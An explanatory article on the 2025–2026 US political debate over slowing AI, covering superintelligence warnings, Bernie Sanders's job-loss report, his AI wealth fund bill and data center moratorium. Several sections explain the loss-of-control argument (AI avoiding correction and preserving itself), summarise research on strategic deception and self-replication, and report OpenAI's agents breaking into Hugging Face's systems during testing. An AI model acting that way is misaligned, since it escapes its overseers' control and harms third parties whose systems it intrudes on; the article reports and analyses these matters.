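# AI risk as a political argument for slowing the industry: the US debate of 2025 and 2026

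## What superintelligence means and how it entered American politics

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In 2025 and 2026 several American politicians, most notably Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, argued that the AI industry should slow down. They based this on warnings about superintelligence and on complaints about jobs, water, electricity, concentrated wealth and a possible financial bubble. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, sponsored one bill to halt the construction of AI data centers (buildings full of specialised computers that train or run AI models) and another to ban superintelligence. Some Republicans gave similar warnings for different reasons.

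Superintelligence has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to write into law. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used the word to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field that matters. Hardin (2026) set a lower bar in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A machine that narrowly beat every person at most tasks and failed badly at the rest would meet the institute's definition but not Bostrom's.

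Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and people already use them every day. Superintelligence is a forecast about what these models' successors could become.

Some AI companies have promised to stop development under certain conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the safety frameworks of twelve developers. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development until its safeguards meet a set standard. Meta's framework also requires the company to stop development at the highest level. These promises are voluntary, and no standardised outside audit checks whether a company keeps them.

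### The worry about losing control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the worry to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 as a question: "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" His testimony is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The argument behind the question goes like this:

1. AI systems become better than people at the work that gives people power over their surroundings, such as planning, research, persuasion and writing software.
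2. Developers cannot reliably set what such a system tries to do. They do not write its behaviour line by line. They train a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and nobody fully understands how the result works inside.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. A system that pursues a goal competently therefore has a reason to gather resources, keep itself running and avoid correction. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
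4. A system that is more capable than its overseers may succeed in avoiding correction, and people may get no later chance to fix the mistake.

Russell used social media to illustrate the trouble with giving AI systems goals. Companies trained algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms did so by manipulating users and polarising societies. He called this the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. He thought the problem was worse with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers do not even know what objectives the models have absorbed from human text.

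*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include both AI systems that actively undermine control measures and people who passively cede control, with "no clear path to regaining control" in either case. The passive kind can happen without any AI system rebelling, if companies and agencies simply hand over one decision after another. That makes it closer to ordinary political complaints about who runs things.

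Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and the best-known sceptic, argues that a machine will have no desire to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in. Believers in instrumental convergence reply that a machine could try to preserve itself because doing so would help it achieve some other goal. Other critics doubt that the necessary capability will arrive soon. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports estimates as early as the late 2020s, as well as doubts that current technology could ever reach that capability.

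Experiments only partly support the argument. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies against eight properties that would make an AI system hard to control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without human help. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole of it, and would carry over to real use. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that supporting evidence exists but has significant flaws; the rating is not an estimate of probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support. The two available studies on autonomous replication conflicted, and the evidence on situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) leaned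 against models having it.

Three of the six authors list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation, so hostility to the warning is unlikely to explain the cautious verdict. The bigger limitation is that the studies covered only models available up to mid-2025. None of them gave strong reason to expect the same behaviour outside an artificial test.

In July 2026, an incident outside the laboratory added to this evidence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. OpenAI later revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken in during internal testing. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its agents. OpenAI had lost control of the agents for a time, but this fell well short of the irreversible loss of control that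 the argument predicts.

### Believing a warning and using it

Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect of it guides how people judge it. Someone can frame the same data center as a source of construction jobs, a drain on a town's water or a step toward uncontrollable machines. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) traced such frames in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and in 57 interviews with AI professionals. Whether to slow AI down or speed it up was already one of the three main disputes they found in their data, which ended in 2024.

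*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined a sample of articles from January 2022 to October 2024. It found that left-leaning US outlets gave the most prominence to socioeconomic and environmental risks, and right-leaning outlets to malicious use. The sample excluded paywalled articles, so it may misrepresent coverage in the larger newspapers. Still, a left-wing senator who ties superintelligence to jobs and water is probably linking an unfamiliar danger to worries that many of his listeners already read about.

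Politicians who repeat warnings about superintelligence may believe them, may be using them to support an older cause such as curbing large companies, or both. They can do both in good faith. Someone who has long distrusted billionaires, and then concludes that a few of them are building something dangerous, has two honest reasons to want them stopped.

Outsiders cannot know whether a politician believes the warning about AI risk, but some evidence helps. Earlier statements show whether the politician gave the warning before it was politically useful, although a late convert may simply have noticed that AI improved. The text of a bill shows what its sponsor was trying to fix. A cap on water use could protect a town's wells but would not affect the training of a dangerous model, which would require a limit on how capable a model may be. A halt to all new data centers bears on both problems,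 so it is poor evidence of which one the sponsor had in mind. It also matters whether the politician has angered donors, party leaders or building workers for the sake of the warning, or has used it only to argue for what supporters already wanted. Whether the politician is sincere does not settle whether the warning is true.

### History before 2025: a pause letter and two hearings

Arguments combining jobs, corporate power and loss of control predate the bills of 2025 and 2026. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March that year, included all three. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. During the pause, the labs were to write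 shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The signatories also raised questions about propaganda, automating "all the jobs", machine minds that might replace people, and losing control of civilization. They said decisions on these matters should not rest with "unelected tech leaders". By early May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Andrew Yang, a presidential candidate in 2020.

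Congress took up the subject on 16 May 2023, when Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired a hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The record is another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Blumenthal quoted Altman's description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare. Altman's reply was about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was.

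Later that month, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a statement that left less room for that reading. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Politicians who wanted to warn about the industry could now quote the executives who ran it.

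At the subcommittee's July hearing, where Russell spoke, Blumenthal took the literal danger more seriously. He called for research on countermeasures against AI that resists being switched off, though he still mentioned job losses alongside extinction. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. Both men had therefore stated their concerns about AI well before the events of 2025. They later introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which deals directly with loss of control. By the tests above, that is evidence that they believe what they say about the risk.

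### The October 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement much shorter than its 2023 pause letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work can proceed safely and under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The 2023 letter had called for a pause of at least six months on any system more powerful than a named model. The proposed prohibition had no fixed end date and covered a technology nobody had built. Opponents objected that no precise threshold separates superintelligence from very advanced AI, and that a ban would be hard to enforce. Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

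The signatories came from across American politics. They included Steve Bannon, the strategist and ally of Donald Trump; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. More than 1,000 people had signed at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015. In the press release, Hardin's list of dangers began with "economic displacement and disempowerment" and ended with extinction, so people could sign out of concern about either. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of US adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the unregulated status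 quo, though people could reject the status quo without opposing a race.

Politicians attached four complaints to the warning:

- AI will take people's jobs faster than the economy creates new ones.
- Data centers use so much water and electricity that nearby residents face shortages or higher bills.
- Investors have put more money into AI than it can earn back, and a crash would hurt people who never invested.
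- The profits of AI, and the power that comes with them, will go to a few very rich owners.

By the summer of 2026, people close to the industry were also asking for delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed holding off superintelligence until 2040. After the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Fortune, the labs wanted government-backed guidance that could make a slowdown verifiable and bind every company at once, because a company that slowed alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The same reasoning applies between countries, and a recurring objection to any American pause is that it could give China an advantage.

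### How a proposal becomes law

A member of Congress introduces a bill by filing its text, which does not commit anyone else to act. The bill then goes to a committee, a group of members who handle one subject, and most bills go no further because the chair never schedules a vote. The majority party chooses the chairs, and Republicans held both chambers in 2025 and 2026, so a bill from Sanders needed Republican help to advance. A bill that leaves committee must pass the House and the Senate in identical form before it reaches the president, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Bills that have not passed when a two-year Congress ends lapse, and the Congress elected in 2024 ends in early January 2027.

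A discussion draft is text that a member of Congress circulates for comment before introducing it as a bill, and it has no formal standing. Preemption is the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same matter. It caused fights in both 2025 and 2026 because states can regulate AI while Congress does nothing, and a federal law could cancel their rules without replacing them with anything comparable.

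| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence |
| 9 February 2026 | The institute announces a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI rules |
| 4 March 2026 | Conservative, progressive and civil society groups publish shared "pro-human" principles on AI |
| 9 July 2026 | Axios reports the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040 |
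| July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion, and OpenAI reveals that its own AI agents caused it |
| 29 July 2026 | Fortune reports on a letter seeking a government-backed, verifiable way to slow AI |
| September 2026 | Alex Sobel, a member of the British Parliament, introduces a bill to prohibit superintelligence |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
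| October 2026 | Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" |
| 3 November 2026 | Americans vote in the midterm elections for Congress |

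## Bernie Sanders's warning about jobs and concentrated wealth

On 6 October 2025 Sanders published a report forecasting that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. His staff on the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP), where he was the senior minority member, wrote the report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025). According to his office, he also wrote an opinion article for Fox News that morning, which presented the forecast to a mostly conservative audience.

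The staff argued that AI would continue a long transfer of income from workers to owners. By their figures, productivity had risen 150% since 1973 and corporate profits more than 370%, while the average worker's real wage had fallen by nearly $30 a week. The eight richest Americans held over $2 trillion, more than the poorest 59% of the country combined, and all eight ran or owned large parts of technology companies such as Amazon, Nvidia and xAI. The staff called what these companies were building "artificial labor". The report is about work and wealth and does not warn of extinction. Superintelligence appears in a table of layoffs and executive pay, where the staff quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling investors that it is "now in sight".

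The comparison of wages with profits is weaker than it looks. ITIF's *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025) pointed out that the staff had compared average pay per worker with total profits. Growth in the workforce raises total profits but not average pay. ITIF, a think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, instead cited a 649% rise in total wages, but that figure starts nine years later and seems to include inflation, so it does not settle the matter either.

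### How the staff arrived at 97 million

ITIF mocked the staff for asking ChatGPT how many jobs it would kill. They did use a chatbot model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but they asked it about single tasks, not about whole occupations or numbers of jobs. They worked in five steps:

1. They took O*NET, a federal database that breaks occupations down into tasks. It had detailed tasks for 774 occupations: 11,905 "core" tasks and 3,733 "supplemental" ones.
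2. GPT-4.1 put each task into one of four classes for the next ten years: not automatable, automatable with a human in the loop, partly automatable, or fully automatable. The question covered robots and other machines as well as language models.
3. They combined the ratings into one automation score per occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.
4. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced.
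5. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, using Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, and added up the results.

For heavy truck drivers, for example, the staff's estimate is 47% displacement, or 1,031,940 lost jobs, which implies a workforce of about 2.2 million. The calculation does not account for whether freight companies would find driverless trucks worth buying, whether states would allow them, or whether cheaper freight would lead people to ship more.

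The staff did not publish the rule for step 4, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose GPT-4.1 had rated all of a driver's tasks as partly automatable. One rule that fits the published description would count "partly" as half and remove half the drivers, although every truck would still need somebody for the rest of the work. Another would remove only jobs whose tasks were all fully automatable, and so would remove no drivers.

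The results also seem to count some workers twice. Dividing jobs lost by percentage lost gives about 3.9 million workers in each of two occupations, home health aides and personal care aides. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one employment figure for the two occupations together, so the staff probably applied both percentages to the same people. That would inflate the total by between 1 million and 1.6 million jobs, which is small beside 97 million but suggests that nobody checked the table closely.

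A method like this can cheaply rank occupations across most of the economy by one standard, a language model's rating of how automatable they are. But it cannot show how many people will be out of work. GPT-4.1's ratings are estimates based on text, and the staff reported no comparison with human experts and no margin of error. They also counted only losses, so the 97 million figure leaves out any jobs that AI creates.

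The staff took the idea of rating tasks from a study by OpenAI researchers, who measured how many tasks language models could affect but did not predict job losses. Schor (2025), a sociologist at Boston College who testified to the committee three days after the report came out, described how much that study's estimate depended on its assumptions. Language models could affect more than half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs, or 46% with expected advances in technology.

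The staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their result "one potential future". Sanders was less careful when he described the 100 million figure as something the report had found and added, "I am afraid it may be an underestimate" (quoted in Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers*, 2025).

### Critics and a partial defence

Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, objected that automating a task is different from eliminating a job, since the worker often moves on to other tasks. He guessed that the staff had treated the share of tasks that could be automated as the share of workers who would lose their jobs, but said the method was too vague for him to be sure.

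Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, and Pethokoukis both compare the forecast with ordinary job turnover. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, noted that Americans leave or lose 4 to 6 million jobs a month. That is at least 480 million over ten years, so 100 million would be about a fifth of the total or less. This comparison makes the forecast losses look too small, because most of those people leave a job that somebody else then fills. Pethokoukis's figure is more useful because it counts only jobs that employers eliminate. They eliminate nearly 2 million a month and usually create more. That comes to about 240 million in a decade, so the staff's 97 million would raise job destruction by about 40%. Whether unemployment rose would depend on whether job creation also rose.

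ITIF argued that automation would create jobs. It accused the staff of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. It reasoned that when a company saves money through automation, people receive the savings as lower prices, higher wages or profits, and spend them on things other people make. ITIF also cited an earlier forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of jobs were at risk. The occupation they had ranked most at risk, insurance underwriting, grew by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021, while the one they had ranked safest, recreational therapy, shrank by 8.9%. However, two occupations are a small sample, and the period ends before ChatGPT existed. ITIF also misdescribed the Sanders report's method as a ranking of tasks by complexity.

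Schor came closest to defending the forecast. She did not endorse the 97 million figure and said that nobody yet knew what the effects would be, but she urged Congress to "prepare for worst case job scenarios". Her main evidence was research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on the US economy since 1947. For four decades, new kinds of work appeared about as fast as machines displaced the old. After 1987, displacement was faster than the creation of new work, and demand for labour stagnated. This weakens ITIF's reassurance from history but does not overturn it, because most people still found jobs after 1987. Weak demand for labour can, however, hold down pay without raising unemployment.

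### Employment by late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled (HRD America, December 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies had attributed to AI (Fortune, December 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Spread evenly over ten years, the staff's forecast comes to about 808,000 lost jobs a month, so Goldman's count for three and a half years equals about eight days of losses at that rate.

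The labour market of late 2026 does not look like the start of a loss on the scale the staff described. This does not refute a forecast that runs to 2035, since losses could come late and fast. The Goldman count also depends on what companies choose to say. An employer can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or stop hiring without announcing it.

*AI and the American Workforce* (Palagashvili, 2026), a review of the research for a HELP subcommittee in July, found no broad job loss from AI. Palagashvili is a labour economist at the Mercatus Center, which generally favours free markets. In nationally representative business data, about 95% of the firms that used AI reported no change in total employment. About 44% used it to help workers with their tasks, 10% to replace tasks and 11% to create new ones.

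The worrying evidence comes from two studies, which found that fewer people aged 22 to 25 were getting into occupations where AI can do much of the work. Palagashvili doubted that AI was the main cause, because job postings in those occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and young people in other occupations were doing worse too. Schor had cited contrary evidence from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Its study found that unemployment between 2022 and 2025 rose most in the occupations most exposed to AI, though neither pattern identifies a cause.

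Some of the missing young workers may be self-employed, so payroll records don't include them. Palagashvili found that the number of self-employed people without staff rose 20% from 2022–2023 to 2025 in the ten occupations most exposed to AI, and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. She did not claim that AI caused the difference. If it did, job counts would miss part of the effect, because someone who moves from a salaried job to freelance work still counts as employed but may lose health insurance and a pension.

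### The op-ed of April 2026

The Wall Street Journal published Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* on 2 April 2026, and ScheerPost (2026) reported on it the next day. Sanders opened with a Quinnipiac poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 5% thought the people leading its development represented their interests. He then asked six times how "we" can rush forward, each time giving a different reason not to.

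| Reason, in his order | What he offered in support |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Predictions by Elon Musk and Bill Gates that machines will do most or all work |
| Human relationships | A poll in which 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions |
| Privacy | A prediction by Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, that constant recording will keep citizens "on their best behavior" |
| Democracy | Deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video and audio |
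| Electricity, water and the environment | A Meta data center in Louisiana that will use as much electricity as 1.6 million homes |
| Extinction | Warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the 2023 pause letter |

The questions run roughly from what readers already fear to what they may find hard to believe. Since they all lead to the same conclusion, a reader can reject the last one and still agree with Sanders because of the first, and someone worried about extinction can ignore the electric bills. This helps the argument win support, but it also treats very different kinds of claim alike. Anyone can check an electric bill, while extinction is a forecast on which experts disagree. The difference shows only in the line under the headline, where the list of what AI kills ends with "maybe the human race".

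On jobs and privacy, Sanders supports his case by quoting the billionaires he accuses. Readers who distrust Musk may well believe him when he seems to admit what he is planning, but Musk also sells robots and gains if investors think they will replace everyone. Sanders wrote that AI could displace "tens of millions of workers" rather than use his staff's figure of 97 million. He was less careful about the pause letter, which he credited to "more than 1,000 AI experts", although its signatories included Andrew Yang and others from outside the field.

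Sanders raised extinction last, and his explanation for the earlier concerns extends to it too. He blamed a handful of billionaires who decide without democratic input, and concluded that the American people must decide the future of AI. That explanation fits jobs and privacy well, because owners choose whom to lay off and what to record. It fits loss of control less well, because if developers cannot reliably set what a very capable system tries to do, a publicly owned company could lose control of one too. Sanders could answer that owners racing for profit take more risks, which is plausible, but he did not make that argument in the op-ed.

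A few days later, in *What We Need to Ask Ourselves About AI* (2026), an article for The Nation, Sanders began his list of dangers with oligarchy and job loss and again ended with the threat to humanity. By the end of the year, extinction had become his main warning. On 2 December, Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that he was urging Congress to act before advanced AI escapes human control.

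### Remedies, from a shorter week to a robot tax

The October 2025 report ended with a list of proposals. Sanders wanted a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. He wanted large companies to give workers at least 20% of their stock and let them elect at least 45% of the board. He also called for a "robot tax" on automation, easier union recognition, guaranteed pensions, paid family leave and a ban on stock buybacks.

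The shorter week connects most directly to the forecast. Cutting it from 40 hours to 32 removes a fifth of each person's working time. If AI let people produce 25% more per hour, a company could make the same amount with the same number of staff. Schor argued that this had happened once already, when annual hours in rich countries fell from about 3,000 in 1870 to about 2,000 in 1970, so that economies had to replace a third fewer jobs than they otherwise would have.

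Rinehart thought the robot tax would fail because of the difficulty of defining a robot. Factories use programmable controllers on lines where people still run the machines and check the products, and he could not see how a law would distinguish those controllers from robots. ITIF called the analysis a "setup" for policies that Sanders already favoured. Many of the policies do predate the analysis: Schor had testified for the shorter week in 2024, and Sanders had published a report on pensions that year. Most of the list would appeal to his supporters even if AI eliminated no jobs. The exceptions include the robot tax, an end to tax breaks for automation, severance paid in stock to workers displaced by AI, and a requirement that companies report layoffs caused by automation.

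None of these measures would stop anyone from training a more powerful model. The taxes would make it more expensive to install AI in a workplace, and the rest would mostly change who gains from it. Sanders began seeking a delay in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the bill to halt new data centers. The bill's conditions included protection for workers. In April, several of the country's most prominent union leaders joined him at a press conference. According to Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, they included Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers.

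### The public wealth fund

On 18 June 2026 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. Sanders argued that AI companies had built their models from the books, songs, code and conversations of hundreds of millions of people without permission or payment, so the public should own half of the result.

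Companies would pay the tax in stock rather than cash. A company with 100 million shares would have to create another 100 million and hand them to the Treasury, and an investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. Sanders called this a one-time tax, but the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* also covers later share issues. If the company gave its employees 10 million new shares, it would owe the fund another 10 million. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, objected that the bill would override company bylaws on issuing stock.

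The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. It would therefore reach well beyond the few developers of frontier AI. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* explains that a company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI operations, and the two companies could not share directors or own stock in each other.

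Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The bill sets the annual payout at 5% of the fund's value, which for a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million people. Those payments would use nearly all of the $350 billion, leaving little for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions. It is also unclear where the cash would come from, because the fund would hold stock, the bill says that no payout shall require selling it, and leading AI companies pay small dividends or none.

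Sanders said that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". A commission of seven would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors, who could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit. Half the votes in a company is enough to block a shareholder resolution, though not to pass one alone. But the president would nominate the commissioners from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. In 2026 Republicans held all three posts, and they could have chosen people who wanted AI to go faster. The bill also forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. Slowing several labs at once might break that rule, and slowing only one would let the others pull ahead.

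The annual payments would also give voters a reason to oppose delay, or anything else that held AI companies back, if everyone's cheque grew with the value of those companies. Leddy quotes a related objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally while it owns part of them. DeHaven also rejected the comparison with Alaska and Norway, whose funds hold revenue from resources that those governments already owned or controlled. Sanders's claim that AI is a public resource is meant to answer this, and the case for the bill largely depends on that claim.

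The bill cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk as supporters of the general idea. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund, Anthropic a sovereign wealth fund, and Musk income cheques from the government. These proposals do not amount to support for giving up half their stock. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

### Parties in 33 parliaments

Politicians in other countries mostly talk about AI and work quite differently. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US House of Representatives, between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual keyword search found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, and Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 5,317 that connected it with work. The model then recorded whether each speaker described AI as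 a threat to workers or an opportunity, and which remedies the speaker proposed. The researchers did not give it the speaker's party family. On 538 speeches that a person had also coded, the model and the person agreed 97.8% of the time about whether the speech concerned AI and work. On a second set of 190, chosen to be difficult, agreement fell to 85.8%.

Investment in AI and help with adopting it made up 55.2% of the remedies speakers mentioned. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. Among radical-left speeches that gave a clear view, about nine in ten described AI as a threat to work, and restriction was those parties' main remedy. Greens were evenly split between restriction and investment. Social democrats described threat and opportunity about equally often but leaned towards investment. Radical-right parties, like conservatives and liberals,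 called AI an opportunity, although earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right.

Sanders's diagnosis, his robot tax and his proposed halt to data centers all put him with the radical left. Chueri and Törnberg would class the tax and the halt as restriction. Their data doesn't include his speeches, because the study covers lower houses and he sits in the Senate. His proposals for shorter working hours and payments to the public are more unusual. They count as compensation in the study's scheme, and compensation was rare in every party family, including the radical left. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people have yet lost out to AI for parties to organise around compensating them.

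## The bill to halt data center construction: water, electricity and delay

On 16 December 2025, ten weeks after the jobs report, Sanders posted a video calling for a moratorium on building data centers. He was probably the first member of Congress to back one, as Davidson (2025) reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. Environmental groups had proposed it before him. Food & Water Watch called for a national halt in October, and people mostly dismissed the idea, one of its directors recalled in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). According to Undark (2025), more than 230 groups wrote to Congress in December, warning that AI and data centers threatened the country's climate and water security, among other things.

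Sanders gave different reasons. He wanted the halt to "give democracy a chance to catch up". According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders calls for halt on AI data center construction*, he talked in the video about who was pushing AI, what it would do to the working class, and children who get their emotional support from it. Davidson noted that Sanders did not mention the climate.

Sen. Bernie Sanders added the local complaints over the next two months. In a television interview in late December, which WCBM (2025) quoted at length, he brought up electric bills. On 23 February 2026, after Denver's mayor announced a moratorium there, Sanders's office released a statement that began with land, water and electricity costs, then turned to the loss of tens of millions of jobs and finally to experts' fear that AI could "escape human control". The timing suggests that Sanders started from a wish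 to slow AI and took up the local complaints as more towns objected to data centers, though he may have cared about both all along.

On 25 March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), and Ocasio-Cortez joined him at the launch. His office openly stated the bill's purpose in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), saying it would "slow down the development of AI".

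### What the bill contains

Many bills open with findings, which give Congress's reasons for acting and have little legal force. The findings in S. 4214 begin with ten entries about the dangers of AI. Six are mainly about jobs, such as a prediction by Ford's chief executive that AI will eliminate half of US white-collar jobs within a decade. Another quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe people out. The only entry about resources concerns the electricity that a Meta data center in Louisiana will use. None of the findings mentions water. The bill also gives the net worth of five billionaires, including $826.6 billion for Elon Musk. These figures fit Sanders's argument about who is making the decisions, but they have no bearing on whether the billionaires' predictions are right.

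The findings then list six calls to regulate or slow AI, including the 2023 pause letter and the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Two come from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both men had supported slowing down only if other countries did too. The findings include that condition, which a halt to American construction alone would not meet.

The halt would cover any "artificial intelligence data center", and a site can meet that definition in either of two ways:

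- A company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale".
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts of power, and it has either dense racks or liquid cooling. A rack is a cabinet of computers, and it counts as dense here if the site can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to it. Liquid cooling means piping liquid to the components or submerging them in it.

The halt would cover a 25-megawatt weather center whose liquid-cooled computers run physics simulations and no AI, because the site draws more than 20 megawatts and uses liquid cooling. A 15-megawatt site that runs a bank's customer-service chatbot on air-cooled racks of 10 kilowatts each would be too small to meet the power test, so the halt would cover it only if one bank's chatbot counts as AI "at scale". The bill does not define that phrase, so an agency or a court would have to decide. A company could not avoid the power test by splitting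 one large campus into small buildings, because the bill counts connected sites with the same owner as one.

No construction or upgrading could "commence or proceed" at covered sites. Builders would have to stop work on half-finished data centers, but those already running could keep operating. The halt would last until Congress passed laws to ensure everything in this table.

| What the new laws would have to ensure | Main concern |
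|---|---|
| The federal government approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" | Safety |
| Policies prevent AI from displacing workers | Jobs |
| The public shares in the wealth of AI companies | Wealth |
| New data centers do not raise consumers' utility or electricity bills | Household bills |
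| New data centers do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | Climate and environment |
| Affected communities can approve or reject a data center | Local control |
| New data centers receive no government subsidy | Public money |
| New data centers create union jobs with strong labour standards | Wages |

Only the condition on federal approval deals with dangerous AI. It requires approval before a product is released, but a company can lose control of a model it has not released. A rule about releases would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during internal testing.

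Construction could restart only after Congress met every condition. Making AI safe would not be enough if cities could still offer tax breaks to data centers, and a town worried only about its electric bills would have to wait for Washington to set up an approval system for AI products. Some conditions are very strict. The condition on bills, read literally, would rule out a data center that added a dollar a year to its neighbours' costs.

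Even then, the halt would continue until one of the new laws expressly ended it. Without that clause, a developer could sue and argue that Congress had already done enough. The clause keeps the halt in place whenever Congress does nothing, and since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, 41 senators could usually keep it going. But a later Congress could repeal the whole act without meeting any of its conditions.

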